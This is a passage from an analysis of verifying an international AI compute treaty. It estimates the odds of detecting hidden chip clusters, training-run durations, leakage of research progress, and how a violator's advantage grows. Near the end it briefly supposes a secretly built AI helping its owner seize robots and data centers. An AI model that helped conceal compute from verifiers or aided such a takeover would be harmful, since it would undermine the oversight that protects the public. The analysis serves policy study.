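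The chance that a hidden cluster will be found sometimes rises, for example when a scientist defects, a new satellite goes into orbit, or an analyst re-examines old pictures after a tip about something else. A violator can't predict when this will happen, and it can't remove evidence that another government has already collected.

The chance of discovery builds up over time, so it does little to deter short projects. If the chance is 10 percent a year, it is less than 1 percent during a three-week training run. The violator could also be discovered while preparing the site or while keeping the chips there after the run, but after the run the model may already be finished.

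A long search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence of compliance than it might seem. Suppose a government initially sees a 20 percent chance that its rival has a hidden cluster. If its search had a 41 percent chance of finding a cluster that existed within five years, finding nothing in that time should lower its estimate to about 13 percent. If the search had only a 14 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent.

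### Inspections and false alarms

An inspector inside a building can see whether it contains AI chips, which no satellite can do. But the host has to let the inspector in, and the verifier has to know which building to ask about. Baker and colleagues list these inspections among the supplementary methods because they depend so heavily on other evidence to identify the right place.

The MIRI draft allows at most 20 inspections on suspicion in each country each year. If other evidence has narrowed the search to 200 sites, one of which holds the cluster, 20 inspections chosen at random have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If 2,000 sites remain, the chance is 1 percent. For a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents in a large country, 2,000 plausible sites could easily remain.

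Inspecting only buildings that two detection methods both flag shortens the list of sites to visit. In a country with a million commercial buildings, if satellite analysis and electricity records each wrongly flagged 1 percent, each method would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only about 100 buildings, and inspectors could visit them all in five years. Requiring both flags would also miss more real clusters. If each method detected 80 percent of them, only 64 percent would be detected by both.

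In practice the errors would overlap. A cold store has heavy cooling equipment and a steady demand for power, so it could easily set off both alarms, as could any data center doing ordinary work. Inspectors could visit these buildings once and take them off the list, but a violator might later move chips into one that had passed.

Rahman cites as a precedent the New START nuclear arms treaty, under which the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year. Those inspectors visited facilities that the two governments had already listed. The right to search for an unlisted cluster is harder to negotiate, because the verifier may ask to see almost anything, including military bases that have nothing to do with AI.

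Each visit may also reveal secrets, which gives even an honest host a reason to refuse. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, argues that more intrusive checks expose more valuable information, while limits on the checks leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more intrusion. If most inspections find nothing, the host will say that the accuser is spying, and the accuser may hesitate before asking again. If the verifier waited for stronger evidence before each request, it would inspect fewer innocent sites but also fewer guilty ones.

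## What a hidden cluster could achieve

A hidden cluster is worth building only if it can do something the treaty stops everyone else from doing. The value of 60 for a hidden cluster in the payoff example was invented. A real estimate has to start with how much training a cluster could do, then allow for the chips an AI project needs for other work.

### How long a training run would take

The time a run takes is its total FLOP divided by the cluster's speed. One H100-equivalent performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a project gets half of that in practice, 10,000 of them perform 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, takes 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days.

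| Cluster in H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 396 years | 1,980 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 231 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 116 days |
| 500,000 | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 23 days |

A violator that trained with 8-bit numbers, as Scher and colleagues assume, could halve all of these times.

The last column is the size of the training run that produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, the largest known run according to Epoch AI. Larger runs have probably happened since, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One outside guess is that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which would take 100,000 chips about ten months.

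But a violator may not need a run that large. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed to a detail published by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the company's frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used considerably less. Anthropic clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks. A reader replied that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Even so, some of the models within that limit pushed the frontier forward. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months, and a competent violator might well be able to conceal a cluster of that size.

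The longest times in the table are unrealistic, because no sensible project would spend 3.2 years on one run. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months. An ordinary developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. A hidden project may be unable to get new chips, but it can still wait for better algorithms.

If algorithms improve threefold each year and a project can't switch methods mid-run, delaying the start by s years makes each operation worth 3ˢ times as much but leaves less time before the deadline. The best run then lasts 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months, as long as the deadline is at least that far away. A violator with 3.2 years would do better to wait 2.3 years and train for the last 11 months, which would achieve as much as starting at once with 3.4 times the computing. On these assumptions, the largest run worth doing is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000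 chips and 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP on 16.

One reader of the MIRI draft used the 1,980-year figure to argue that the draft's 16-chip limit was too strict. The reader wanted an undeclared cluster to need about 50 years to match the largest existing models, even if algorithms improved tenfold, and calculated that a limit of 64 H100s would achieve this. MIRI replied that the draft's ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, far less compute than those models used. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would also use up the reader's tenfold margin in about two years.

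### Experiments, copies and AI researchers

Final training runs use only part of the computing that a developer needs. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments. The final run for GPT-5 used less computing than the one for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If the final run used a fifth of a project's computing, a project with a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for 3.2 years, while the final run alone would take under eight months.

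A hidden project could avoid many of these experiments by copying others' work. The developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 published detailed accounts of methods that had already worked. A project can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic says distillation and evasion of export controls have let Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. Anthropic competes with those developers and wants tighter controls, so its account isn't neutral. Under a treaty, a violator might distill a model it could legally use at a declared site.

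A violator that stole a finished model's weights, the parameters set during training, could skip the training run and would need chips only to run the model. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for every parameter in use. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and an H100 runs it at 10 percent of the chip's rated speed, the chip produces 500 tokens per second. That is enough for ten copies writing 50 tokens per second each, so a cluster of 10,000 chips could run 100,000 copies. The number could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model, but even 20,000 copies would be a large staff for a secret cyberattack or weapons project.

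H100-equivalents are a poor measure for this kind of work because they count only arithmetic speed, not memory or the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A violator that had withheld its chips years earlier would miss this improvement but could still use better software. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though part of that decline came from better hardware.

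The copies could also do AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems taking over more of the work of building their successors. This would help a hidden project that couldn't recruit enough trusted experts. But the copies would need chips to run and more chips to test their ideas, so a project with few chips would have to choose between running more copies and running more experiments.

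### Why Plan A expects a hidden project to be slow

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, the hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents. About half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the hidden project has about 1/200 of the computing that everyone else devotes to AI research. One member of the AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would have about 1/30 of the computing that the leading companies had before the deal.

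Astral Codex Ten considers a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing, six times as large as the one in that branch. The AI Futures Project calculates that this project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

A reader of the scenario was baffled that the hidden project seems to need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, even though the deal makes research public. The same forecasters expect superintelligence in 2031 without a deal, and the deal takes full effect in 2030, so the reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten. The reply was that computing is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little of it.

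The AI Futures Project's estimate of "more than a decade" is sensitive to how strongly research speed depends on computing and to which rival the hidden project is compared with. If research speed is proportional to computing, a project with 1/200 of a rival's chips takes 200 years to do one year of the rival's work. If research speed grows only with the square root of computing, it takes about 14 years. Compared with a single leading company that has 30 times as much computing as the hidden project, the square-root rule gives about five and a half years. The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model than these calculations.

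The same member estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a hidden project surpasses top human experts undetected before 2040. Another member's 20 percent estimate covers more outcomes, including a project that is only on track to overtake the deal. The 10 percent estimate is low partly because the verifier would monitor how people use the best legal models, so a violator would have trouble using them for secret AI research. But a violator with stolen weights could run the same models on its own unmonitored chips.

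### How much progress would leak

The co-author who made the 20 percent estimate also estimated how much of the progress at declared sites would reach hidden projects under three levels of secrecy. The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from more computing for training. Hidden projects can get the first half through leaked ideas and the second through stolen weights, because anyone who copies a trained model also gets the benefit of the computing used to train it.

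If a is the share of progress in algorithms and data that leaks, and w is the share of model weights that leaks, the total is

leakage = 0.5a + 0.5w

| Level of secrecy | Algorithms and data leaked (a) | Weights leaked (w) | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
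| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The co-author's table labels the figures for algorithms and data as the share "defended," but the arithmetic behind the totals works only if those figures are the share that leaks.

Under total research transparency, developers publish all training code and algorithms and keep only the weights and some data secret. Under filtered transparency, a selected group of researchers and auditors works in long-term isolation and passes agreed safety findings to the outside. Algorithmic security isolates them almost completely. The co-author prefers a good deal of transparency despite the leaks, because governments and outside experts need the information to make sound safety rules. Plan A is meant to limit the damage from leaks by having declared projects improve mainly through more computing, which a hidden project can't copy.

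The result depends heavily on that choice. If 80 percent of progress came from algorithms and data, leakage under total transparency would rise from 38 to 56 percent. If only 20 percent did, leakage would fall to 21 percent. The estimate for weights is also an average, and a single theft could leak far more. A violator that stole the best current model would gain the benefit of all the computing that went into it, bringing total leakage up to that point to about 84 percent.

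Even 38 percent may understate what a hidden project could draw on, because the figure covers only progress after the deal begins. The project would also have everything that was public beforehand and its own discoveries.

### Why the computing requirement falls

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested how far limits on computing would slow the improvement of algorithms. MIRI's statement that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s comes from this study. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then used the original papers to estimate the total FLOP and the speed of the hardware used for each one.

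Some of the most important innovations took little computing to develop. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. One H100 at half its rated speed could repeat them in 22 hours. A cap on hardware speed equal to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nine innovations used a negligible number of operations because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only short tests. Some of those tests still required a lot of hardware. For example, testing one method for dividing a model among many chips used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

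Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. Researchers also use computing to test ideas that fail and to check that successful ones still work in much larger models. The researchers in the sample had plenty of chips, though, and people with fewer would probably have found ways to test the same ideas with less computing. The study also leaves out everything after the first stage of training, where much recent progress has occurred.

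The amount of computing used to develop new innovations is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028, excluding those that use negligible computing, will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The MIRI draft's limits would then seriously hamper legal researchers, who would need about four years to do that much computing on 16 chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do it in 2.3 days, so growing requirements would do little to stop a hidden project of that size.

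Newer evidence suggests that the computing needed for a given ability is falling at least as fast as the threefold yearly rate MIRI cites. About a year after Grok 4, Anthropic was advancing the frontier with models that used at most a fifth as much computing as Grok 4 had. The comparison is crude because xAI may have used its chips less efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at the evaluation group METR who thinks more efficient use of computing is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

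A treaty would probably slow this improvement, but by an uncertain amount. Suppose a violator wants to train, in 116 days, a model as capable as one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing. It would need 100,000 H100-equivalents if it started at signing, and fewer if it started later.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Chips needed at signing | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rate (3 times a year) | 100,000 | 410 | 2 |
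| One-third of that rate (1.44 times a year) | 100,000 | 16,000 | 2,600 |
| One-tenth of that rate (1.12 times a year) | 100,000 | 58,000 | 33,000 |

The top row is hard to believe over ten years, because a frontier model wouldn't fit in the memory of two H100s and progress may slow as researchers use up the easier ideas. The middle row matches MIRI's guess about what would happen if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier algorithms. At that rate, a 10,000-chip cluster that is too small when the treaty is signed would become large enough in a little over six years. It would take two years at the current rate of progress and 21 years at a tenth of the current rate.

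Wear would offset only some of this. In the pessimistic case for a violator, a cluster that ran constantly for five years would lose 58 percent of its chips. Even then, if algorithms improved at a third of the current rate, the cluster would be 2.6 times as capable as it was at signing. A violator that could buy new chips would gain even more, because computing per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year, according to an estimate Barnett cites.

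Small clusters might benefit less than these figures suggest. One reader of Plan A argues that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress pays off mainly in very large training runs, but gives no source for the number. The claim could be true even though researchers discovered many of these improvements on a few chips.

Others fear a sudden breakthrough much more than steady improvement. By one common estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the same as one H100. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, a hidden cluster of any size would be extremely dangerous. A contributor to the Plan A discussion replied that sudden leaps requiring far less computing than frontier systems have been rare, and that people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. That record is a reason to think a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year, but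 it is less reassuring over the decades a treaty is meant to last.

### How the violator's gain changes over time

A hidden project's gain is the difference between its own AI and the best AI available at declared sites. A project that reproduces a 2026 model in 2036, for example, gains nothing if everyone is already allowed to use that model. The treaty's limits on declared projects therefore largely determine how much a violator can gain from a hidden cluster.

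Without a treaty, a hidden cluster of fixed size would soon be of little use, because the largest training runs have been growing fivefold each year. The MIRI draft caps declared runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do a run about 140 times that size within its first year, and better algorithms would increase its lead after that. Under Plan A, declared projects keep improving until the mid-2030s, which makes it harder for a small hidden project to catch up. It would narrow the gap during the pause that follows, because it would keep improving while declared projects did not.

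In a debate about destroying the world's chip factories instead of building more data centers, one of Plan A's authors argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give a government little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one in a world without advanced computing. In that world, the hidden project might by 2040 have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress.

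A critic replied that an advanced AI would have fewer robots, factories and chips to use in such a world. The violator would have to build more of them to turn the AI's intelligence into power, and other governments would notice and bomb them. Under Plan A, the robots and data centers would already exist, and a secretly built AI could help its owner take control of a few percent of them. Each argument seems right about one factor. Strict limits give a hidden project a larger lead, and a highly automated economy makes any lead easier to exploit.

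Deterrence becomes harder as the gain from hiding a cluster rises. If the value of the hidden cluster in the payoff example rose from 60 to 200 while costs and penalties stayed the same, the verifier would need a 48 percent chance of finding it to deter a violation, instead of 19 percent. If declared projects pulled ahead and the value fell to 15, a chance of just over 2 percent would be enough. A government deciding at signing whether to hide chips would also have to consider their later value, and might hide a cluster that had no immediate use.

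Koopmanschap and Barten note that as the clusters that matter become smaller, more parties can build them. When the treaty is signed, perhaps only the United States and China could assemble 100,000 chips in secret. If 2,600 chips were enough ten years later, they would cost about $80 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and companies could afford.

If nothing stops this process, Astral Codex Ten expects that academic-grade hardware will eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. At that point no agreement between distrustful governments could work, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Some cheap measures could delay this, but preventing it might require authoritarian controls or much slower economic growth. Plan A would therefore try to work out how to make superintelligence safe within a decade or two, before the hidden chips become powerful enough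 to matter. The MIRI draft would instead restrict research on algorithms, and those restrictions would have to keep working for as long as the treaty lasted.
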